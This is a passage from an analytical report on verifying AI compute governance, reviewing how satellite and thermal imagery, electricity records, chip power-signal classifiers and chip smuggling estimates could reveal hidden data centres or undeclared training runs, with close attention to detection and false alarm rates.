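The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is narrower, consisting of two case studies. It gives no count of sites or total in gigawatts to compare with Epoch AI's. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's database and drew on information collected for it, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

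The first case is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The method was to line up free satellite images from May 2024 to November 2025 with the developer's press releases. When the developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, an image from the day before showed disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows foundations still unfinished, and the visible metal framing was only nearing completion in August. (The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".)

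The earliest image, from May 2024, is the most instructive for anyone looking for secret sites. It shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, but nothing that suggests a data centre. Khazna had not yet announced the location.

The second case is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. An analyst could infer from an image that a new substation would supply about 150 MW, because it was roughly the same size as a neighbouring one with a published capacity. The local utility's later statements matched this estimate. Estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

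In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images can't show chips but defends using them to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. Epoch AI's results since then support the Federation's view on power, but Heim and Pilz still seem right about chip type.

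The Federation of American Scientists is pessimistic about finding data centres whose locations aren't already known. Even very large ones may look too generic to pick out, and smaller ones can sit inside existing buildings. Substations in hot countries are often indoors, cloud can hide a site for long periods, and automated detection is still mostly an idea. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one pass over a country the size of France would cost at least $8 million. That cost is a smaller obstacle for a government than for a researcher, but sorting through all the large buildings in the images is harder than paying for them.

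### Whether a site is running

A finished building can stand for months without chips, so the cooling capacity outside shows only the upper limit of the computing inside. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated the operating capacity at Abilene at 0.6 GW. Six days later, an updated version estimated it at 0.3 GW. This correction by a factor of two exceeded the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI allows for error in measuring equipment, even though Abilene was one of the most closely watched data centres in the world. Epoch AI estimates that even a fully running site typically averages 60–80% of its capacity.

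Ordinary satellite images offer some clues to whether a data centre is operating. At Horinger, Epoch AI treated coloured smears on the cooling-tower fans as a sign that a building was running. The smears appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, and the blades move in between. Epoch AI also treated water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside as signs of operation. In March 2026 one building had its towers in place but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not yet count it as operating at full capacity. One of the campus's three zones lacks the cooling that AI work would need, which suggests that its buildings are used for something else.

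Thermal images measure activity more directly, if the pixels are small enough. Public thermal data from NASA's Landsat satellite have a resolution of 100 metres per pixel and are collected every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating city temperatures. Each pixel covers 10,000 square metres, while Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10 MW AI facility has a floor area of about 2,000 square metres, so its heat would blend into its surroundings.

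The British company SatVu sells much sharper images, at 3.5 metres per pixel, with each scene covering 16 square kilometres. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu's sales pitch to investors, claims that the company can see which substations and cooling systems are under load, and can often detect a site going live days or weeks before any announcement. It also promises oversight regardless of weather, which a thermal satellite can't provide because thick cloud blocks infrared.

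SatVu's main example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company describes its data as a near-real-time view of activity (Lagonsin, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, 2026), but the image was probably more than two years old when SatVu released it in January 2026. The company's first satellite worked for only six months in 2023 (The National, *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings*, 2026), and its successor, HotSat-2, did not launch until 30 March 2026. A thermal image also can't show whether a site is mining bitcoin or running AI, because the chips used for both turn electricity into heat in the same way.

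HotSat-2 began commercial operations in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* reports that it captured activity at a Cuban oil refinery two days before the authorities announced it. This is encouraging, but one observation of a refinery does not establish an error rate for detecting data centres. Lagonsin's figure of "up to 20 revisits a day" refers to a future constellation, planned to have eight satellites according to The National.

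The best thermal evidence from anyone other than a vendor came from an aircraft. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned a flight over Colossus. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reports that thermal images from the flight showed 33 of the site's 35 gas turbines giving off heat, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. The images exposed undeclared activity, but that activity was power generation, and the group already knew where to fly. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can also close its airspace to such flights.

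### Where the cooling stops standing out

Koopmanschap and Barten work out, in an appendix on satellite surveillance, how a facility's appearance changes as it shrinks.

| Computing power | Heat | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mainly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
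| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | A few condensers beside a 12-metre container | Commercial buildings of many kinds |

A data centre of the largest size stands out because it has an unusual amount of cooling for such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, but only 3% of those at or below that size do. A data centre of the smallest size does not stand out, because 43% of all American commercial buildings have the same general kind of packaged air conditioning.

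Most of the cooling towers in that 3% are presumably modest rooftop units, while Koopmanschap and Barten have in mind tall arrays on the ground. They give no separate rate for arrays, which is the false alarm rate an analyst would need.

Some sites in Epoch AI's data also don't fit the table neatly. Abilene uses air-cooled chillers at about 147 MW per building, so a building without cooling towers can still be large. Its many rows of chillers are the visible sign of its size. Amazon's standard data centre buildings are harder to assess because they have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them. The group expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. For now, satellite images can lack the usual signs of cooling even at a large site whose owner isn't trying to hide it.

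Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) gives the 10 MW boundary some experimental support. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognised every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Nothing in the sample fell between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true boundary could be anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten give neither the number of larger facilities nor a false alarm rate. If there were 20 larger facilities, for example, and the classifier found them all, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. They concede that their 10,000 H100e figure rests on this single analysis, and that more effort might reveal smaller facilities.

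### The missing blind test

None of this gives a detection rate for sites that someone is trying to hide. Epoch AI could study most of its sites because a company, a reporter or a permit office had already revealed something about them. A project that stayed out of the news and filed no public permits would be missing from the sample without anyone noticing. Epoch AI's closest reported example of a discovery from images alone was in New Albany, Ohio, where its staff found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site. But they were already searching a business park where they expected to find a data centre.

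The missing detection rate strongly affects how much a failed search lowers the chance of a secret project. In the earlier example, a search with a 90% detection rate found nothing, and the chance fell from 10% to about 1%. If satellites detect only half of hidden sites, the chance falls only to about 5%, and if they detect one in ten, to about 9%.

Nobody appears to have published a blind test that would settle this, in which analysts search for data centres without being told where any are. Clymer's classifier comes closest. A search on the necessary scale is practical, at least for other targets. *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale* (Nazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembles more than 1.3 million image tiles from five regions of South and Central Asia, at about 15 cm per pixel, to test ways of detecting kilns. Kilns have a characteristic layout, though, and data centres vary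 much more.

To test how well data centres can be found in images, an independent referee could obtain a complete list of large sites in a region from a grid operator or tax authority and keep it secret. The searchers would receive only images of the whole region, without company names, permits or news. The images should predate any announcement of the sites, because people may remember famous sites and image-recognition models may have been trained on images of them. The searchers would mark every building they suspected and give each a probability before the referee revealed the answers.

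The referee would then score the results separately by size and type of cooling. The region, or several regions together, would need at least 30 data centres in each size band. If the searchers found all 30, the referee could say with 95% confidence that the detection rate was at least 90%. To show a false alarm rate below 1%, the searchers would have to flag none of 300 look-alikes, such as cold stores, hospitals, bitcoin mines and data centres without AI chips. Even a search that good would serve mainly as a first filter, because with rates of 90% and 1%, and one hidden site in every 1,000 buildings, a flagged building would have only about an 8% chance of being a hidden site.

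A second round that added permits and news would show how much of Epoch AI's success comes from the images and how much from the text. Both rounds would involve sites that were unadvertised but not deliberately hidden. Concealment would presumably lower the detection rate, so the result would be an upper limit for hidden sites. A government could get a more realistic estimate by running the test on its own territory and including its classified data centres, whose purpose it already conceals. It could publish the result without revealing the locations.

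## Electricity records and power-signal experiments

Investigators can use electricity data in two ways. They can search utility and grid operator records for a large unexplained load, which might lead them to a hidden site even if the building looks ordinary from above. Or they can put a sensor in a known data centre and use the fine pattern of its power draw to tell training from other work.

### Searching for a load that nobody can explain

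An AI cluster's load is high, continuous and flat. In an appendix on power monitoring, Koopmanschap and Barten list innocent customers with the same profile. At 10 MW, these include chemical plants and large hospital and university campuses, as well as the smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines mentioned earlier. A utility will notice a load of that size but can't tell from the size what it is for. At 1 MW, telephone exchanges and cold stores also fit the profile. At 0.1 MW, the load looks like that of a mid-size commercial customer, of which the United States has millions. The lowest proposed threshold for a training ban, 10^24 FLOP, corresponds to about 0.4 MW for 100 days, so power records would be a poor way to enforce such a ban.

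Koopmanschap and Barten rate power monitoring as fully effective only for sites of around 100,000 H100e whose owners do not try to hide them. For unconcealed sites of 10,000 and 1,000 H100e, they rate it as partly effective. If the owner tries to hide the site, they rate it as partly effective at 100,000 H100e and ineffective at the two smaller sizes.

These ratings are based only on the load. A utility also knows the customer's name, address and line of business, so a regulator could rule out most of the lookalikes one by one. For example, a real smelter takes deliveries of raw material, and a real cold store has lorries at its gates. The relevant false alarm rate is the share of innocent flat loads still unexplained after such checks, which could be small even in a country with thousands of flat loads.

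Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out because they are also buildings full of chips that run day and night. The US government has listed 137 mines, which suggests that officials can identify many of them. But mining is legal in the United States and most of the operators had little reason to hide their mines, so the list can't be used to estimate what share of concealed sites officials would detect.

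Searches for illicit cryptocurrency mines and stolen electricity are a closer parallel, since the people responsible want to avoid attention. But when someone bypasses a meter, the utility delivers more electricity to a district than it bills for there, and investigators can use the gap to decide where to look. A hidden data centre that pays its bills creates no such gap, so a detection rate from theft cases would probably be too optimistic for hidden computing. The false alarms would also differ, because a faulty meter can look like theft but doesn't look like a data centre.

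Koopmanschap and Barten regard power records and overhead images as independent, and expect the two together to narrow the list of suspected sites more than either alone. This seems right for missed sites, since a building can look ordinary and still draw an unusual amount of power. It is less convincing for false alarms, because a large cold store has both a flat load and a lot of cooling equipment, so the second sign adds little once an analyst has seen the first.

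The most serious weakness of power records is that even perfect utility records show little or nothing if the owner generates electricity on site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation relatively straightforward at any size.

Generating power on site creates other signs. A gas generator turns perhaps 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, so a 38 MW data centre with its own generators gives off about 95 MW of heat instead of 38 MW, and it needs a fuel supply to match. At xAI's Memphis site, the turbines are visible in thermal images. But generators may soon become weaker evidence, because new policies could make it normal for data centres to generate their own power. As more innocent sites install generators, the likelihood ratio for having one moves towards 1.

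A foreign investigator also can't search the records without the help of the country's utilities.

### The rhythm of a training run

At a known site, changes in power draw can help distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute for a moment and then pause to exchange results before the next step. Their power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle at most sites because requests arrive and finish at different times.

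Researchers have looked for signs of AI training at three distances from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses counters built into GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a current probe clamped around the power cables of one GPU. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) does the same but analyzes the measurements differently. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulates a meter where electricity enters the building.

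| Study | Hardware | Readings per second | Training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models | 1 | 98.9% of 30-second windows | 3.06% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 10 million | 97% of all five-second traces classified correctly | Included in the 97% |
| Kimpson | One H200 | 200,000 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | 0.6% during inference, 0.1% when idle |
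| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated data centre | 20 (2 are enough) | At least 96% of five-minute windows | 1%, set in advance |

These rates are not directly comparable. They cover windows of different lengths, and each study chose its own mixture of innocent work.

### Counters inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari tested the widest range of hardware and workloads. They made 1,404 runs, of which 867 were training (421 disguised), 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier used nine readings, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. It also worked on unfamiliar hardware, with more than 99% accuracy every time they trained it on eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth.

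The researchers then spent five rounds alternately improving the disguises and the classifier, trying 20 families of disguise. Disguises stopped working once the classifier had learned from them, but new ones sometimes succeeded. In the first round, the classifier caught between 59% and 100% of runs under a disguise it had not seen before. It caught 43–87% of runs under the hardest disguises, which came from an attacker with full knowledge of how it worked. Disguised runs on several chips at once were the easiest to catch, at 99.6% or more, which is encouraging because a large training run needs thousands of chips.

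Training is hard to disguise partly because it takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. Someone hiding a training run can slow it down or mix it with other work, but either choice delays the model. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to covert cryptocurrency mining. Gangwal and colleagues had earlier used hardware counters to detect such mining, and predicted that a miner might escape detection by mining less, which would reduce profit.

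All these results depend on genuine readings, but a data centre's owner controls the software that reports the counters and could falsify its output. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that their method needs tamper-proof counters and a secure channel to the inspector. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that tamper-resistant ways of reading the counters do not yet exist.

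Another study of chip readings, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. The researchers used a single GPU and gave their verifier only power traces from training Llama language models as a reference. Traces from training Qwen, another family of language models, were close to that reference. Traces from inference and from training ResNet-50, an image classifier, were further away. Traces from training BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. Calculating a detection rate from these distances requires choosing a cut-off, and BERT's position suggests that the choice would matter.

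### Probes outside the chip

Using the inspector's own probe avoids the problem of forged counters. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 ordinary traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and another 680 traces of disguised training. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model. The update draws less power than the work around it.

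Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, each on a detector that had learned from the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised the last figure to at least 98%. They set the rule so that it caused no false alarms on one group of recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had held back. The disguises slowed training by 28–69% in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown.

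The 97% in the table is the overall accuracy across three categories: training, inference and non-AI work. It counts missed training and false alarms together, so an analyst can't use it as the rate of either.

In Kimpson's reversed approach, the operator declares what the chip will be doing, the inspector records the current while the chip does exactly that, and the monitor then raises an alarm at anything different. The monitor doesn't need examples of disguised training to learn from. Over a test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared activity, but only about half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idle time. For inference alone, the test therefore shows only that the false alarm rate is probably below 6.3 an hour.

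Even one false alarm in 8.8 hours adds up across a large cluster. If each of 29,000 chips had its own probe and produced false alarms at this rate, the inspector would receive about 3,300 an hour. The inspector would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them at the same time. That rule is reasonable for a large run, but Kimpson tested only one chip running one small model.

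An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. The method also depends heavily on the reference recording. If the operator contaminates the recording with training, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later test the monitor with known training. A recording from a single day is also not enough, because a monitor using one wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

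Kimpson also tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published detectors, which had both performed well on the pair's own H200 recordings. On Kimpson's recordings, the version hardened against disguises flagged every window in which the chip was reading users' prompts, a normal part of inference. The other version flagged only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed the hardest hidden training run. Both studies used the same chip model and type of probe, so a change in workload and recording method was enough to invalidate the published error rates. An inspector would need to measure the false alarm rate again at each site.

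### A meter at the entrance

Inspectors may never be allowed to put a probe on every chip. A single meter where power enters the data centre is easier to install and protect, but it measures the combined power use of thousands of chips and everything else in the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests whether the rhythmic power pattern of training can still be detected in that combined reading.

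The rhythm is harder to detect because it drifts. Every chip waits for the slowest one, and the slowest one varies. In the simulation, a simple test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of steady runs, but only 59% when the rhythm wandered by about 0.1 cycles a second and 23% at 0.4. A tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy detected every run at the same amounts of drift. It divides a five-minute recording into short overlapping frames, measures how strongly each possible rhythm stands out in each frame, and finds the best slowly changing path through the frames.

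A simple meter is enough if it takes two readings a second and each reading averages over no more than half a second. Averaging over one second blurs the rhythm, and detection falls to 32%.

The researchers then tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the tracker still caught at least 95% of training windows in 43 of them. The strongest disguise they found hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but it worked less well over longer periods. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% for a whole run, the test flagged 44% of these disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would hardly help catch the 26 runs (13%) that escaped, because evidence was not building up against 25 of them.

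In an experiment on real hardware, this disguise also increased the computing needed to produce an equally good model by 93%, or by 81% after the researchers had tuned the disguised run's settings. If the higher figure held for a 10^26 FLOP run of 100 days, the evader would need about 56,000 H100s instead of 29,000, and 73 MW instead of 38 MW. But the experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, so the increase could be quite different for a large model.

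The detection rates are weaker evidence than those from the single-chip experiments, because all the power traces from the data centre were simulated. The model of training power is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference power themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. They also left out large-scale energy storage, which could smooth out the rhythm before it reaches the meter. Operators may install storage anyway to protect the grid, so its presence would not show bad intent. An inspector could respond by moving the meter to the side of the storage nearer the computers.

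### What an alarm is worth

Rahman and Tajdari measured a detection rate of 98.9% and a false alarm rate of 3.06% on real hardware, which give a likelihood ratio of about 32. Suppose an inspector checks one 30-second window at each of 1,000 sites without hidden training and at one site with it. The classifier would flag about 31 of the 1,000 sites and almost certainly the one with hidden training, so a flagged site would have about a 3% chance of being the one with hidden training.

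In practice there would be more false alarms, because the 3.06% rate applies to each window, not each site. A day contains 2,880 windows, so at this rate one compliant chip would cause about 88 false alarms a day. An inspector who acted on every flagged window would soon have to visit all 1,000 sites.

Requiring many windows of power data to be flagged doesn't prevent false alarms at sites whose ordinary work always looks like training. In an appendix, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulates five loads that train no model, including a power controller that cycles on and off and an inference service whose requests arrive in regular bursts. Three detection methods, each set to a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary inference, flagged every one of these loads as training at least 97% of the time.

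The tracker's 96% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate imply a likelihood ratio of 96, with 10 false alarms in 1,000 innocent sites. If 50 of those sites ran loads like these, there would be about 60 false alarms and the ratio would fall to 16. Finding out how many real data centres run such loads would require a survey.

### How much hidden computing a meter leaves room for

A regulator may also need to know how much computing took place. Some sites will have permission to train models below a threshold, and the rhythm of training will appear in their meter readings whether or not they stay below that threshold. Kimpson and colleagues used Nvidia A100 chips to test a method that adds up the electricity used and calculates how many operations it could have powered. They found that the method works poorly against an operator who is trying to cheat.

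The energy used per operation varies. On the A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format and also on the values in the calculation. A meter records only total energy, so the same reading could come from a small number of high-energy operations or a large number of low-energy ones.

An inspector has to accept any total that honest work could explain, including honest work at its most expensive. If the declared work was in fact cheap, the difference is available for hidden work:

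hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of cost per declared operation + range of overhead energy) / lowest cost of a hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Suppose the inspector can confirm the number format of the declared work. Each declared operation then uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and the chip's overhead power is uncertain by 41 W. If declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, the uncertainty in its power use is about 143 W. Adding the overhead uncertainty leaves 184 W unexplained, enough for 3.6×10^14 hidden operations a second at 0.51 picojoules each. That is 1.16 times the chip's top speed in the declared format, which is 3.1×10^14 operations a second. Hidden work could exceed that speed by using a faster number format.

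This is a worst case, and no real schedule may reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of jobs that drew the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work, and the hidden work reached 0.41 of capacity. The true limit for this chip is therefore somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16. The worst case falls if the inspector knows more:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
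|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also, hidden work uses the 16-bit format usual for training | 0.66 |
| Instead, the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Also, hidden work resembles one of two language-model workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| Also, the chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 |

The last three rows apply only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, which Kimpson and colleagues say no method can currently provide. Without it, re-running the declared work leaves the figure at about 1.

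If these shares carried over to H100s and every operation counted equally, a declared site could hide 10^26 operations in 100 days with about 28,000 chips at a share of 0.41, or nearly 200,000 chips at 0.059. These numbers are rough because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips and do not extend their limit to whole data centres. The hidden work behind the 0.41 figure also used a low-precision format that they consider unsuitable for training a frontier model from scratch.

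The same three researchers wrote the more favourable study of data centre power, and the two results are compatible. The rhythm of power use can show that something like training is under way, but total energy use is a poor guide to how much. A meter can therefore give an inspector useful evidence at a site that has declared only inference. At a site permitted small training runs, the meter can't show whether a run exceeded the limit, so the inspector needs other evidence, such as records that allow the work to be re-run.

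### Sites without a meter

Every experiment above used a sensor on a known chip or at a known building. An unknown site has no such sensor, so a 99.9% detection rate doesn't measure the chance of finding that site.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 6% chance of undeclared training at a declared data centre and a 4% chance of it at an unknown site, and that at most one of these is true. It puts perfect meters in every declared data centre and detects no undeclared training. The total chance of undeclared training falls from 10% to about 4.3%, all of it at the unknown site. The chance of training there has risen slightly from 4% because the government has ruled out the declared data centres.

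Ordinary electricity records are too coarse to show the rhythm of training steps. Utilities typically record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour, and a 15-minute reading averages over about 900 steps. The records can show that a load is large and flat across intervals, but not how it varies within them.

In a country whose utilities cooperate, investigators could first search electricity records for flat loads without a good explanation, then place a fast meter on the utility's side of each of those connections. The meter could distinguish a bitcoin mine from a training run, which neither the records nor a heat image can do. The search would miss any site that generates all its own power.

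## Chip purchases, trade records and missing hardware

A site that generates all its own power still has to get its chips from someone else, and few companies can make them. Investigators can therefore start at the factory and try to account for every chip. They can also look for diversion, in which chips go to someone other than the buyer named in the export papers.

The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia chips to China since October 2022, and most of the public evidence on diversion concerns chips smuggled there. Someone equipping a hidden site would leave gaps in the records similar to those left by smugglers.

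### Subtracting the known chips from the total

Chip accounting starts with the number of chips made and subtracts those at known locations and those scrapped. The remainder is the number of chips with no known location. These numbers are invented:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made | 10,000,000 |
| At known locations | 9,900,000 |
| Scrapped | 70,000 |
| Remainder | 30,000 |

The remainder of 30,000 chips is about the number of H100s needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. But if the count at known locations could be wrong by 2% in either direction, or 198,000 chips, the true remainder could be anywhere from zero to 228,000, so the 30,000 figure is hardly evidence that any chips are missing.

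In the same example, suppose that 95% of counting errors are within that 2%, and that investigators set the alarm threshold so that chance alone would push the remainder above it 5% of the time. They would detect a hidden cluster of 29,000 chips about 9% of the time, so an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of less than 2. To detect the cluster 90% of the time with the same false alarm rate, they would need a count accurate to about 0.2%.

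Real totals are even larger. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a tally of 20.2 million chips, and a 2% error in that would be about 400,000 chips. Counting installed chips from satellite images would produce a much larger error than 2%, because the analyst has to estimate power and then convert it to chips, and both steps add error. Sales records also have gaps. Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries, as Tom's Hardware explains, and may not know where they end up.

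A register of every chip's serial number, owner and location would let an inspector look for a particular chip in a particular rack, instead of estimating missing chips by subtracting one large total from another. No outsider has such a register. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends two steps towards one. Exporters would notify the US government whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold on, and chips would carry software that lets their owners prove the chips are not in China.

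### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling to China

Without a register, analysts have to extrapolate from known smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

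Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling into China. The first uses indictments and investigative reporting about chips leaving the legitimate supply chain, and the second uses reporting on sellers of smuggled chips inside China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and then reach a buyer.

The first estimate begins with a list of twelve alleged cases, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips (141,000 H100e). The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing (111,000 H100e).

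Epoch AI describes the 282,000 figure as "neither a ceiling nor a floor". It could be too high because courts have yet to test most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly says that only $510 million worth of servers arrived there, although other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

This difference can be large. In one case, according to the US Department of Justice, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that, according to the plea deal, are believed to have reached China.

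Epoch AI therefore reduces the list before scaling it up. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, as did between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips in question, and that reporting is about 80% accurate overall. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling that comes to light, with a central guess of about 25%.

In a rough version of this calculation, three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the other cases add up to about 190,000 H100e. Taking 80% of that leaves about 153,000.

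| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full simulation of the diversion side gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone can therefore account for almost the whole width of the interval, and a rate of 10% produces the upper end. (Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% range of 10–80% for the rate, while a note gives 10–60%.)

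Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This reasoning is plausible but too imprecise to show whether the rate is closer to 25% or 50%.

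Using one detection rate for all schemes may also be a mistake, since large ones are probably easier to notice. If 60% of the computing power in schemes as large as Supermicro and Megaspeed was detected, but only 10% in smaller ones, the rough calculation would give about 455,000 H100e. More than half of that would come from the smaller schemes, which make up only a tenth of the original list.

### The view from inside China

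The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and contacted 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Midpoints of about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each would give 120,000 chips, though a few very large sellers could raise the total considerably.

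Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI also scaled the result up, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. The final estimate for both years is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because the method multiplies two uncertain numbers. It could also count some chips twice, since several brokers can offer the same stock.

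Epoch AI combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a value from each and taking a weighted average, with more weight on the diversion-side estimate. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the interval. The lower end of the combined interval, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either estimate.

Averaging the two estimates narrows the uncertainty, but this is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. Five of the twelve cases appear in both estimates, and both rely on investigative journalism. If both estimates miss the same kind of smuggling because reporters missed it, averaging them would not correct the error.

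Epoch AI also considers it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. The combined estimate supports this, giving only about a 6% chance of a lower total. But the diversion estimate alone gives about a 20% chance, if its distribution has the usual shape for estimates of this kind. Confidence in this lower bound therefore depends heavily on the seller counts and the averaging.

### Why other estimates agree

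CNAS earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 to the CNAS estimate gives 452,000 H100 equivalents for the two years, which is well inside Epoch AI's interval.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of sellers from CNAS and followed CNAS's range for the volume per seller, while ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate. Any error in the CNAS inputs would therefore affect all three. CNAS made one separate check by searching three Chinese online marketplaces. It found 132 listings for restricted chips, with an implied stock of about 100,000 H100s, but describes the data as patchy and likely unreliable.

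The simulation behind the CNAS estimate, built by Timothy Fist and Erich Grunewald, models two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy relatively small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large volumes from server makers and pass on a portion.

Megaspeed would be an example of the second route if investigators' suspicions about it are correct. Megaspeed and Supermicro make up most of Epoch AI's case list. This could mean that most smuggled chips come from large purchases, or that small schemes are rarely discovered.

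### What C4ADS could document

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched official records for restricted chips by name. The quantities it reported in September 2026 are tiny by comparison. Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 showed universities and research institutions acquiring at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million. Trade data for 2023 to 2025 showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

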